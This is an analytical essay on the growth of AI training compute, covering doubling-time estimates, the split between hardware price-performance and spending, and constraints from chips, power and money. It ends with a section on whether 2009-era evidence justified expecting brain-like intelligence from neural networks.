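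With the lower figure, the largest run before 2018 in the table is Google's translation system GNMT, from September 2016, at 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Compute grew about 14,000-fold in the four years from AlexNet to GNMT, which is still a doubling every 3.5 months. The next record came in May 2018. GPT-3, in May 2020, used 47 times as much compute as GNMT, so the record doubled about every eight months between them. On these figures, OpenAI was right about the speed of growth up to 2016, and Lyzhov was right that growth then slowed, but not that it nearly stopped.

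### Did the largest models form a trend of their own?

Sevilla and colleagues explained the disagreement differently. They argued that in late 2015 companies began training "large-scale" models, starting with AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, with 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as models on the ordinary trend. Compute for the large-scale models followed a separate trend, doubling every 9.9 months (2.3-fold growth per year), while the ordinary trend continued as before. OpenAI had combined the two groups, so the arrival of the large-scale models made growth look faster than it was in either group.

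They preferred this account to a single trend that slowed after 2017, partly because they thought a sharp rise in funding explained the largest models. By rough estimates, AlphaGo Zero cost $35 million and GPT-3 cost $4.6 million. But they admitted that it was hard to tell without inside knowledge whether such projects were a different category.

The statistics are weak evidence that large-scale models form a separate category, because the researchers picked those models by eye and then chose a threshold that reproduced their choice. Lower thresholds gave similar results, with 32 models instead of 20 and a doubling time of 11.6 months instead of 10.3. This shows that the growth rate doesn't depend much on where the boundary is drawn, but not that a boundary exists. The gap between the two trend lines also shrank from about 1,300-fold in 2016 to about 30-fold in 2022, which is hard to reconcile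 with two lasting categories.

Epoch AI, the organisation that several of these researchers went on to form, later dropped the definition. Its *Training compute of frontier AI models*, an update with data to May 2024, counts a model as "frontier" if it was among the ten largest at its release. Training compute for these models grew 5.3-fold per year from 2010 until around 2018, and 4.2-fold per year after that. These figures exclude AlphaGo Zero and a sister program, AlphaGo Master. Including them lowers the growth rate after the slowdown to 3.3-fold per year.

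Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that researchers before 2018 were catching up with computing power that already existed, and that runs beyond about 10²² FLOP then needed large dedicated clusters. Whatever the cause, the newer data seem to show one frontier whose very fast growth later slowed somewhat, rather than a third era with its own trend.

### Growth up to 2025, and the missing figures for 2026

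The growth rate for notable models as a whole has hardly changed since the 2022 paper. Using 333 estimates, Epoch AI found that training compute grew 4.1-fold per year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90 percent interval of 3.7 to 4.6. Its more recent table of 428 models has a headline figure of 4.4-fold growth per year, but the underlying regression gives 4.7, with an interval of 4.3 to 5.2. For the largest language models, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports fivefold growth per year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

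The trend is also consistent with the growth in compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Growth of four- to fivefold per year would bring that to between 1 and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI already had data on the later models when it chose the growth rate. Data from before GPT-3 would have suggested anything from three- to sevenfold growth per year.

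The largest estimates in the Epoch AI table are 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025), 3.5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 3 (February 2025) and 2.1 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (February 2025). Companies rarely publish such numbers, so outsiders have to infer them. Epoch AI labels each estimate as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. At fivefold growth per year, a factor of 30 equals about two years of growth.

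The newest or best model no longer reliably uses the most training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI had previously used about 100 times more with each full generation. Developers first train a language model to predict text from a vast collection (pre-training), then train it further on chosen tasks (post-training). Until 2024, most used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New post-training methods then made it possible to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI applied these methods to a smaller model because competitors left it too little time to make them work at the scale of GPT-4.5.

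This is an inference from outside the company, but it shows a weakness in the measure. The final training run can shrink while a company's use of compute grows. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, once the experiments that training compute leaves out are included. It estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. It is also unclear whether the figure for a small model should include the compute of a larger model that generated its training data.

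The table has no entries after September 2025, so it lacks figures for the closed models released in 2026. A September 2026 summary from Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. If the record had kept growing fivefold per year, it would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. Developers may have had the hardware for this. According to an informal forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, was due to have enough chips in 2026 for a run of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, though that does not mean anyone has used them for one run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* mentions a suggestion that xAI had completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but calls it dubious. The public estimates are not enough to tell whether growth has continued or slowed down.

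### Is the break still there in the larger database?

Epoch AI's database now covers more than 3,200 systems since 1950, but its recent published regressions start in 2010 or later, so they cannot show whether growth sped up around 2010. Its 2024 update did note that growth "markedly changes" between the years before and after 2010. Other outlets repeat the finding. For example, Human Progress' *Training computation of notable AI has doubled every six months* quotes Our World in Data for doubling times of about 21 months before 2010 and six months since. These figures match the 2022 results so closely that they probably come from the same source and add no independent evidence.

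If the trend from before 2010 had continued, training compute would have grown about 1.5-fold per year from 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP by mid-2025. The smallest 2025 system in the Epoch AI table, a weather model from Google DeepMind, used 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, around 100,000 times as much. No plausible error in the early estimates could account for that gap, so the acceleration itself is about as certain as anything in this data.

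It is less clear how suddenly growth sped up. Epoch AI has suggested that it may have accelerated smoothly over a long period instead of jumping from one rate to another. It fitted a curve of ever-faster growth to the data since 2010. For notable models, that curve did not reliably fit better than a constant rate, and for the ten largest it fitted worse in every random sample. Any smooth acceleration had therefore largely ended among the largest models by the 2010s. It could have begun well before 2009, since 19 models over 58 years are too few to show whether growth was already picking up in the early 2000s.

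## Did the extra compute come from better chips or from spending more?

Training compute began to grow much faster around 2010, but Moore's law did not speed up. Denser chips alone therefore can't explain the change.

The compute used in a training run is the product of four quantities:

training compute = price-performance × hardware cost × training time × share of peak speed

Price-performance is the peak FLOP/s that a dollar of hardware buys, and hardware cost is the purchase price of the machines in the run. For example, $1 million of chips at 10 billion FLOP/s per dollar has a combined peak of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. In ten days at 40 percent of that peak, the chips do about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Growth rates also multiply, so if price-performance grows 1.5-fold in a year and hardware cost doubles, compute triples, provided the run's length and percentage of peak stay the same. Measured in doublings,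 the contributions add up, so each factor has a definite share of the growth.

### What the move to GPUs can explain

Moving from CPUs to GPUs raised price-performance abruptly. The largest gain Raina and colleagues measured was about 70-fold, or six doublings. After 2010, training compute doubled every 5.7 months, so it grew that much in just under three years.

Even three years is a generous estimate, because the hardware itself probably contributed only a factor of about 8, which is three doublings, or 17 months of growth. Laboratories switched at different times, which would have spread the gain over several years, but each could switch only once. A one-time gain raises the level of compute but doesn't change how fast it grows afterwards, and the fast growth has lasted well over a decade.

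GPUs could still have sped up growth permanently if they had kept improving faster than CPUs. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI tested this on data for 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. They divided each chip's peak speed on 32-bit numbers by its price and fitted a line to the logarithms. Price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95 percent interval of 2.24 to 2.72. AI Impacts had found a doubling time of 2.32 years for CPUs since 1940. So GPUs started ahead of CPUs but improved at about the same pace.

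Among the GPUs in the data, the 26 that researchers had used for machine learning improved slightly faster, with a doubling time of 2.07 years. The difference was not statistically significant, and Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suspected that it partly reflected laboratories choosing better GPUs over time.

### Shorter numbers

Chips also got faster by using 16-bit arithmetic, which the 32-bit figures leave out. A number stored in 16 bits takes half the memory of one stored in 32 and needs smaller circuits to multiply. It is less precise, but neural networks usually tolerate that. Nvidia added circuits for 16-bit arithmetic to its data-centre GPUs in 2016. In 2017 it added tensor cores, which are circuits built to multiply matrices. In each clock cycle, a first-generation tensor core multiplied two 4-by-4 matrices and added a third, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions.

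In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) estimate that these two changes together raised 16-bit speed about tenfold. Nvidia's newer chips also handle 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, and halving the length of the numbers usually doubles the speed. Numbers can't get much shorter, because they need enough bits to be useful. The use of shorter numbers also makes it easy to overstate progress in chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has claimed that GPUs become 25 times as fast every five years, but Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that such comparisons mix numbers of different lengths.

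These estimates allow a rough account of the twelve years from 2010 to 2022, with the hardware gains set generously.

| Source of growth, 2010–2022 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Move from CPUs to GPUs, at most | 70 | 6 |
| GPU price-performance, doubling every 2.46 years | 30 | 5 |
| 16-bit numbers and tensor cores, at most | 10 | 3 |
| Everything else | 2,000 | 11 |
| Training compute, regular-scale trend | 40 million | 25 |

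At least 11 of the 25 doublings must therefore have come from bigger budgets, longer training and better use of the chips. If the move to GPUs contributed a factor of 8, that number rises to 14. The true number is probably higher still, because some of the leading networks of 2010 already ran on GPUs.

### Has hardware progress sped up since?

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected data on 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. Their peak 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, faster than Moore's law, but launch prices also doubled about every five years. These rates imply that 16-bit price-performance doubled about every two years. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chips can fetch data from memory, doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, so programs that move a lot of data gained less.

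Epoch AI has since measured the price-performance of AI chips by dividing the total performance of the chips sold in each quarter by the total spent on them, so widely sold chips count for more. Its measure of performance multiplies operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits, so a chip doesn't score higher for doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long. From 2023 to 2025, price-performance grew 49 percent per year after inflation (with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent), which means it doubled every 1.7 years.

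Nearly all of this growth came from buyers moving to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Price-performance rose only 6 percent per year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year. Three years with a single jump are a poor basis for a trend, but a longer comparison gives a similar rate. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as fast by the same measure. That is 37 times the performance per dollar, or one doubling every 1.7 years.

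Measured price-performance also depends on the seller's profit margin. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e chip has more than three times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB200. But Epoch AI counts Google's chips at roughly what Google pays its manufacturers, whereas the price of a GB200 includes Nvidia's large margin. If Nvidia cut its prices, measured price-performance would rise even if its chips didn't improve.

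Hardware may therefore be improving somewhat faster now than in the 2010s, but even 49 percent per year is far below the four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute.

### More chips, and more expensive ones

In 2018, OpenAI already attributed the fast growth in training compute only partly to better chips. It thought the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used between one and eight GPUs. From 2014 to 2016, large projects used 10 to 100, and adding more brought little benefit. New methods, such as training on very large batches of examples, then made it useful to divide the work among more chips, so researchers could get more training compute by spending more.

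In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. They fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the ten fastest in the world when they started operating. Their performance grew 2.5-fold per year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold per year, so faster chips seem to account for half the growth.

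Better chips account for much less of the growth once their cost is counted, because the fastest chips are also expensive and owners paid for much of the extra speed. The hardware cost of the leading systems grew 1.9-fold per year after inflation, which leaves about 1.3-fold per year for price-performance. Counted in doublings, spending accounts for 70 percent of the growth and price-performance for 30 percent.

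In 2019 the leading system was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, with almost 28,000 chips and a hardware cost of about $200 million. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and an estimated cost of $7 billion. Colossus had about seven times as many chips, each about eight times as fast, but cost 35 times as much, so its performance per dollar was only about 1.6 times Summit's. The real improvement was probably larger, because public projects like Summit often get larger discounts.

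Power needs grew about as fast as cost, doubling every year from 13 megawatts for Summit to about 300 for Colossus, enough for 250,000 American households. Performance per watt improved only 1.34-fold per year.

Traditional supercomputers are a useful comparison because they rely on the same semiconductor industry as AI supercomputers, but mostly have government budgets that grow slowly. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the performance of the fastest ones grew 1.45-fold per year between 1994 and 2023. They attribute the faster growth of AI supercomputers to both specialised chips and faster-growing investment. The comparison isn't exact, because the traditional ranking measures speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which chip designers have neglected in favour of arithmetic on shorter numbers.

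The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of all AI supercomputers, and 90 percent of the cost estimates are probably within a factor of three of the true figures. Errors of that size matter for any single machine but much less for a trend over six years, during which costs grew more than 30-fold.

### A split for recent years

The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020, while Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold per year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 1.43-fold annual growth in compute per dollar, close to the 1.49-fold growth measured from chip sales.

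Cost estimates usually count hardware only for the time a training run uses it. If the cost figure does the same, part of its growth comes from longer runs. Training time has grown about 1.4-fold per year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, so the cost of the machines themselves would have grown about 2.5-fold per year.

| Factor | Growth per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost | 2.5× | 57% |
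| Training time | 1.4× | 21% |
| Price-performance and share of peak speed | 1.4× | 22% |
| Training compute | 5× | 100% |

In a typical recent year, then, better price-performance accounted for between a fifth and a quarter of the growth in training compute. The 90 percent interval for that growth is four- to sixfold per year. Combining the ends of that range with the ends of the range for price-performance puts the share anywhere from 17 to 37 percent.

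The answer is similar when calculated from chip sales, which doesn't require estimates of training runs. Buyers spent about $3.8 billion on the chips that Epoch AI tracks in the first quarter of 2023. In the last quarter of 2025 they spent about $60 billion, or 16 times as much, and each dollar bought 2.5 times as much performance. By this measure, better price-performance accounts for 25 percent of the growth in computing power sold. These chips are also used to serve users and run experiments, so the figure applies to the whole industry, not just training.

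A third estimate, from Epoch AI, divides the growth differently. In leading models since 2018, the number of chips grew 1.69-fold per year, training time 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Faster chips account for a little over a quarter of the combined growth. Training runs may also have reached a larger share of their chips' peak speed, with that share growing about 1.1-fold per year, but only 22 models had usable data.

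Estimates differ most on how fast training costs grew. Pilz and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Cottier and colleagues of only 2.4-fold per year. Training compute grew 4.2-fold per year from 2018 to 2024, so by this estimate rising costs would explain about 60 percent of the growth in compute, compared with 78 percent in the table. Either way, most of the growth came from spending more, including on longer runs.

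These percentages divide up the growth in compute but do not show what would have happened without better chips. If GPU price-performance had stayed at its 2010 level, a machine like Colossus would have cost nearly half a trillion dollars instead of $7 billion, and nobody would have built it. Cheaper computing also makes it worth spending more, because each dollar buys a better result. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which investment paid for more capable systems, which attracted users and further investment. Growth on this scale therefore required better hardware, but hardware had already been improving for decades without producing such growth.

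### A forecast that compute would soon run out of money

If most of the growth came from spending, it should slow when budgets reach their limits. Lohn and Musser (2022), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), predicted that this would happen soon. Their report has the same title as OpenAI's analysis, *AI and Compute*.

They started from OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months and calculated what it would cost to continue that trend at Google's cloud prices. The largest run would cost about $450 million at the end of 2021. By October 2022 it would cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, an American fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion), and by May 2023 as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion). In June 2026 the cost would exceed US GDP.

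Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027, because the compute used for training was doubling every 3.4 months, much faster than prices could plausibly fall. Lohn and Musser thought prices might be falling more slowly than that, or not at all. Cloud prices for GPUs had been flat for years, and Nvidia's A100 gave only 5 percent more 32-bit performance per dollar than the chip it replaced, though using numbers with fewer bits had made training two to three times faster. They also pointed to the limited supply of chips and the difficulty of coordinating many processors. They concluded that the trend would end within two to three years at the latest, and perhaps already had.

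The trend did break. Had it continued, it would have reached about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the release of Grok 4 in July 2025, about a thousand times what that model used. A later CSET paper, *Summary of Scaling AI*, also describes compute for the largest models as growing more slowly at the start of the 2020s than in the 2010s.

The trend was already a poor guide when Lohn and Musser wrote. By their own figures, GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend predicted for its release date. They were right that growth could not continue at more than tenfold per year, but compute still grew four- to fivefold per year afterwards. The largest known training run grew more than 1,600-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4, although they had expected progress to rely more on algorithms and specialised applications and less on simply adding compute.

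Their sense of what a single training run could cost has held up better. At the cloud price they used, training Grok 4 would have cost about $2.6 billion, still less than the fusion laboratory. But they underestimated how much companies would spend on hardware that also serves other purposes. OpenAI had noted in 2018 that companies could afford far more chips than training alone would justify, because they also needed chips to run finished models for users. By mid-2026, Epoch AI put the capital cost of the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion, more than twice the cost of the search for the Higgs boson.

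### Power, memory and money

Chip supply has been tight, as Lohn and Musser expected, but the shortage was mainly in memory and packaging rather than processors. An AI chip combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of fast memory. Advanced packaging joins them on a thin layer of silicon wiring. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's supply of this memory and packaging in 2025, but only about 12 percent of the most advanced logic dies. They could get more logic dies by outbidding phone and computer makers, but getting more memory and packaging required new production lines.

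Monthly chip-packaging capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, rose from about 15,000 wafers at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. According to Epoch AI, packaging was the first major bottleneck, in late 2024 and early 2025. These shortages seem to have limited the growth of computing power without stopping it.

Pilz and colleagues expected electricity to become the main constraint. If the trends they found continued, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, the output of about nine nuclear reactors. They thought the chips and the money were feasible, but no existing industrial site used that much power. Companies could get around this by spreading a training run over several sites, as Google and OpenAI have reportedly done.

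So far, limits on power supply have not kept the largest sites below the trend. Pilz and colleagues' extrapolation was that the leading system would have the computing power of 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips in June 2026 and a million a year later. By November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the equivalent of 1.5 million. The two groups may convert other chips into H100s differently, but the gap is large. Developers can now build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years.

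Money may be the tighter limit in the near term. Until recently, the largest technology companies could pay for data centres with the cash their businesses generated. A June 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares, and further growth would depend on whether lenders and investors expect AI to earn the money back.

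Soon, longer training runs won't be able to make up the difference either. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects leading developers to reach that length around 2027, with a 90 percent interval of 2025 to 2029. After that, growth in compute would have to come from the hardware alone.

Epoch AI found that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The compute used in the largest training runs can therefore grow fivefold per year only if those runs take a rising share of the world's AI chips. There was room for this at first, because Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned systems had about ten times the performance that the largest runs needed. But experiments and paying users compete for the same chips. Unless chip sales speed up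 again, growth in training compute will eventually have to slow to roughly the growth rate of chip sales.

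## Was it reasonable in 2009 to expect brain-like intelligence from neural networks?

In 2009, the most ambitious neural networks ran on one graphics card or a small cluster of computers. They could read handwritten digits and bank checks. Supporters of neural networks had been promising much more for fifty years.

"Brain-like intelligence" could mean that a system matches the breadth and level of human ability, or that its internal workings resemble the brain's. A chess program can beat every human player without working like a brain. An accurate simulation of a worm's nervous system would be able to do very little, even though it would work like a brain. Much of the dispute was about whether similar workings are a reason to expect similar ability.

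In 2009, it was reasonable to expect deep networks to get much better at perception, and to take seriously the possibility that neural networks would reach human-level ability. But nobody had good evidence that they would, and the evidence was far too thin to predict the date within a narrow range.

### Why most researchers preferred kernel methods

Many machine-learning researchers in the 2000s preferred kernel methods, especially the support vector machine (SVM). An SVM stores some of its training examples and classifies a new input by a weighted vote among them. With the popular Gaussian kernel, each example's vote counts more the closer the example is to the new input.

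There were good reasons to prefer SVMs to neural networks. Training an SVM is a convex problem, so the search can't get stuck at a solution that is worse than the best one. A neural network's result, by contrast, depended on its random starting weights and on many settings that people chose by trial and error. SVMs also came with a mathematical theory of how well they would do on new data, and they worked well with a few thousand labelled examples, which was all that many researchers had.

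Choosing SVMs over neural networks meant giving up little accuracy on the usual tests. In 2002, DeCoste and Schölkopf reached an error of 0.56 percent on the MNIST digits with an SVM, and the best convolutional network of 2003 reached 0.4 percent. Vladimir Vapnik, one of the inventors of the SVM, bet a dinner in 1995 that nobody in their right mind would still be using that year's kind of neural network in 2005, and he lost.

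### The argument for depth

Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun made the main technical case against kernel methods in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* (2007). A method that relies on closeness to stored examples needs examples of every variation it has to handle. A car looks different from each angle, at each distance and in each kind of light, so the number of combinations multiplies. A deep network can instead detect edges in one layer, combine them into parts in the next, and reuse the same parts for many objects.

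The standard illustration is parity, which means deciding whether an odd number of inputs are on. Changing any single input changes the answer, so every example's closest neighbours have the opposite answer. Bengio and two colleagues had proved that a Gaussian kernel machine needs at least 2^(d−1) stored examples to compute the parity of d inputs. For 20 inputs, that is 524,288 examples, while a layered circuit needs only 19 components, each checking whether its two inputs differ.

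This is a strong argument against relying on closeness but a weaker one for depth, because a neural network with a single hidden layer of 20 units can also compute the parity of 20 inputs. Unit k switches on when at least k inputs are on, and the output adds the units with weights that alternate between +1 and −1. The sum is 1 when an odd number of inputs are on and 0 when an even number are.

Other proofs showed that some functions need exponentially more components when a circuit has fewer layers, but only for particular kinds of circuit. Bengio acknowledged in *Learning Deep Architectures for AI* (2009) that these proofs don't establish that tasks such as vision need depth. Even if a small deep network exists for a task, training may not find it.

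The better evidence was a 2006 experiment in which Fu Jie Huang and LeCun trained several systems to sort images of toys into categories such as animals, cars and planes, with varying poses, lighting and backgrounds. An SVM working directly on the pixels misclassified 43.3 percent of the test images, a convolutional network 7.2 percent, and an SVM using the features the network had learned 5.9 percent. Convolutional networks have some tolerance for changes in position built in, so the experiment didn't test depth alone. Still, a sixfold difference in error on a task with realistic variation was solid evidence that learned layers of features would do well in vision, though not much evidence that they would be able to reason or hold a conversation.

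### Trying 7,500 vision models in a week

Neural networks might also have done badly because nobody had tried enough versions of them. Pinto, Doukhan and colleagues (2009), in *A High-Throughput Screening Approach to Discovering Good Forms*, pointed out that failures of brain-inspired vision models were hard to interpret, because the idea might be wrong or the researchers might have picked bad settings, built the model too small or trained it too little. They borrowed a method from molecular biology, generating thousands of candidate models and testing them all.

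Each of their models had three layers, and each layer applied between 16 and 256 filters, or small pattern detectors, across the layer below. The program chose the other settings at random too, including the size of the filters, how strongly neighbouring units damped one another and how fast the filters learned. The models learned from unlabelled video. For each patch of a frame, the filter that matched it best became a little more like it. Some models also favoured filters that had matched best on the previous frames, an idea from research on how the visual system learns.

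The researchers trained 2,500 models on clips from the television series *Law & Order*, 2,500 on computer-generated cars and planes, and 2,500 on computer-generated boats. They then froze the filters and trained an SVM to tell cars from planes using each model's output, with 150 images of each for training and 150 new images of each for testing. Among the models trained on *Law & Order*, accuracy ranged from 50 percent, the same as guessing, to more than 80 percent.

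The top models' high scores on this test could have been partly luck, since they were the best of 2,500. So Pinto and colleagues tested the top five on four other tasks, which used new images of cars and planes, boats and animals, two artificial faces, and photographs of two real people pasted onto random backgrounds. The best model beat five leading vision systems on all four tasks, and a combination of the top five did even better. Several rival systems had adjusted their filters to each task, while the new models kept the filters they had learned from television.

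This is good evidence that searching many designs works, but the comparison had limits. Every task was a choice between two categories, which is very far from human vision. The researchers also built their own test images because they thought the standard collections had too little variation in position, size and viewpoint. That was a fair criticism, but rival groups had developed their systems on those collections. The researchers also reported that about one model in 500 was good. This is a weak measure of how rare good designs were, because it is the same share they had selected, five out of 2,500.

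The search took about a week on 23 PlayStation 3 consoles, whose Cell processors work much like GPUs. Pinto and colleagues estimated that a conventional program in MATLAB, a common language for scientific computing, would have needed more than two years on hardware of the same cost. This baseline was slow, like the one behind the 70-fold speed-up that Raina and colleagues reported, and Pinto and colleagues acknowledged that better CPU code was possible. Even if better code had run ten times faster, the search would have taken about ten weeks on CPUs.

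Pinto and colleagues argued that growing compute would let researchers test more and larger models, and so greatly accelerate progress in both artificial vision and the study of the brain. Their experiment supports part of this, since fast hardware helped them find better designs, as the feedback claim predicts. But they varied size along with many other settings, so their main results don't show that larger models were better. They also didn't measure whether the field was progressing faster than before.

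### Does looking like a brain count for anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who wrote widely read blog posts on the subject, thought people expected too much from neural networks for bad reasons. In "The 'Outside the Box' Box", from October 2007, he applied the point from his earlier post "Cached Thoughts" that people often repeat ideas without examining them. He complained that people outside AI kept presenting neural networks as a revolutionary new approach, although the idea was decades old and had not produced general intelligence.

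He gave a more careful argument in "Failure By Analogy" (November 2008). If two things share one property, it doesn't follow that they share another. Like a human brain, an artificial network consists of many connected units working in parallel, but so does an earthworm's brain. He thought networks trained with backpropagation resembled biological ones only superficially. Human intelligence might also owe less to neurons themselves than to the long evolution that arranged them.

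A month later he extended the criticism to hardware in "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) included in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. He listed five ways people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence. One was to count the brain's operations per second, buy a computer that fast and run the best available neural network on it. He accepted that copying a brain in enough detail, or repeating evolution on an enormous computer, would eventually work. But he argued that people who can't explain how their design will produce intelligence have no right to be confident that it will.

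Yudkowsky was right that surface resemblance to the brain is poor evidence, and this defeats the simplest argument for neural networks, but it doesn't show that they would fail. In the same post he remarked that ignorance of how something works is a fact about the ignorant person, not about the thing. That applies equally to sceptics, who couldn't explain how a network might become intelligent but couldn't rule it out either. By 2008 the best argument for neural networks was their experimental results, and the brain served mostly as inspiration.

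Robin Hanson, an economist who was debating Yudkowsky at the time, questioned whether understanding had to come first. He replied that some systems are just a mass of details, which people master by learning the details. He also argued that anyone relying on future insights had to ask how many they would need and how often such insights had come in the past, and he didn't find the record encouraging. Neither of them had evidence about which kind of system intelligence was.

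Biology offered some evidence beyond the general likeness between neural networks and brains. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) discusses experiments in which researchers rerouted visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, and that area became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. Bostrom concluded that much of the human cortex starts out as a flexible, general-purpose learner, so builders might need only a few learning rules rather than a separate design for each ability.

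This made it more plausible that a general learning method could produce broad ability, but it gave little evidence about whether backpropagation could. Bostrom doubted it. He wrote that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, that training time rose steeply beyond that, and that it needed a detailed error signal that real situations rarely provide. He expected progress from studying the brain and made what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists might know enough by about 2012. So a reader could have accepted his case for human-level AI without expecting it to come from the kind of network that researchers were training in 2009.

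### Fifty years of unkept promises

The history of neural networks also gave reason for caution. In 1958, after a demonstration of Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, *The New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see and be conscious one day. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that simple perceptrons could not compute functions such as parity without units connected to all the inputs. Interest fell, then recovered in the 1980s with backpropagation.

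By 1991 hopes for neural networks were high again. In *Logical Versus Analogical or Symbolic Versus Connectionist or Neat Versus Scruffy*, Minsky described researchers who hoped that neural networks would quickly overtake systems that manipulated symbols. Others thought that symbols were the only viable approach. Minsky sided with neither group. Neural networks didn't quickly overtake symbolic systems, and many researchers moved to kernel methods instead.

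This record was a good reason to distrust announcements and predicted dates. It was weaker evidence about what neural networks could eventually do, because the researchers who failed had very little compute. Bostrom made this argument about AI as a whole. Researchers had used machines that did about a million operations per second, which he considered roughly enough for an insect's brain, so he thought their failure was no evidence of what would happen with human-equivalent hardware.

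This defence can excuse any failure until computers are fast enough, and people disagreed about when that would be. In 2005, Bostrom added a postscript noting that the fastest supercomputer had passed his lower estimate of the brain's speed, but that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in AI. This didn't refute him, because he had allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get access to such machines. But for the same reason, his explanation had not yet been properly tested in 2009.

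### How fast is a brain?

The lower estimate came from the robotics researcher Hans Moravec, who started with the retina. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, roughly ten times per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need a billion instructions per second to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10¹⁴ operations per second.

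Bostrom calculated an upper estimate from the brain's connections (synapses). He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second through each synapse and 5 bits per signal. Their product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he gave as 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thought the true figure might be much lower, because many neurons often fire together to send one reliable signal.

Moravec's method starts from a measurement of the computing power used by programs that did a job similar to the retina's. Its weak point is the multiplication, which assumes that the cortex works as efficiently per gram as the retina. Bostrom argued that the retina should, if anything, be more efficient, because evolution had a simple and basic task to optimise there. He also reported that models of early hearing gave about the same total of 10¹⁴. But early hearing is another simple sensory task, so the agreement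 is weak evidence about thinking or language.

Anders Sandberg and Bostrom listed higher figures for the required computing speed in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap for copying a particular brain into a computer. The speed depends on how much biological detail the copy must include.

| What the computer must reproduce | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| The brain's function, judging by the retina (Moravec) | 10¹⁴ |
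| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Signals through every synapse (Bostrom) | 10¹⁷ |
| Each neuron's firing | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10²² |
| Concentrations of chemicals within each neuron | 10²⁵ |
| Behaviour of individual molecules | 10⁴³ |

Most experts at the workshop behind the roadmap thought a successful copy of a brain would need between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ operations per second. A machine that only has to match human ability could need far fewer, because it doesn't have to preserve one person's mind or work the way a brain does. Bostrom called it a good bet that simple standard units could replace neurons, but nobody had shown that they could.

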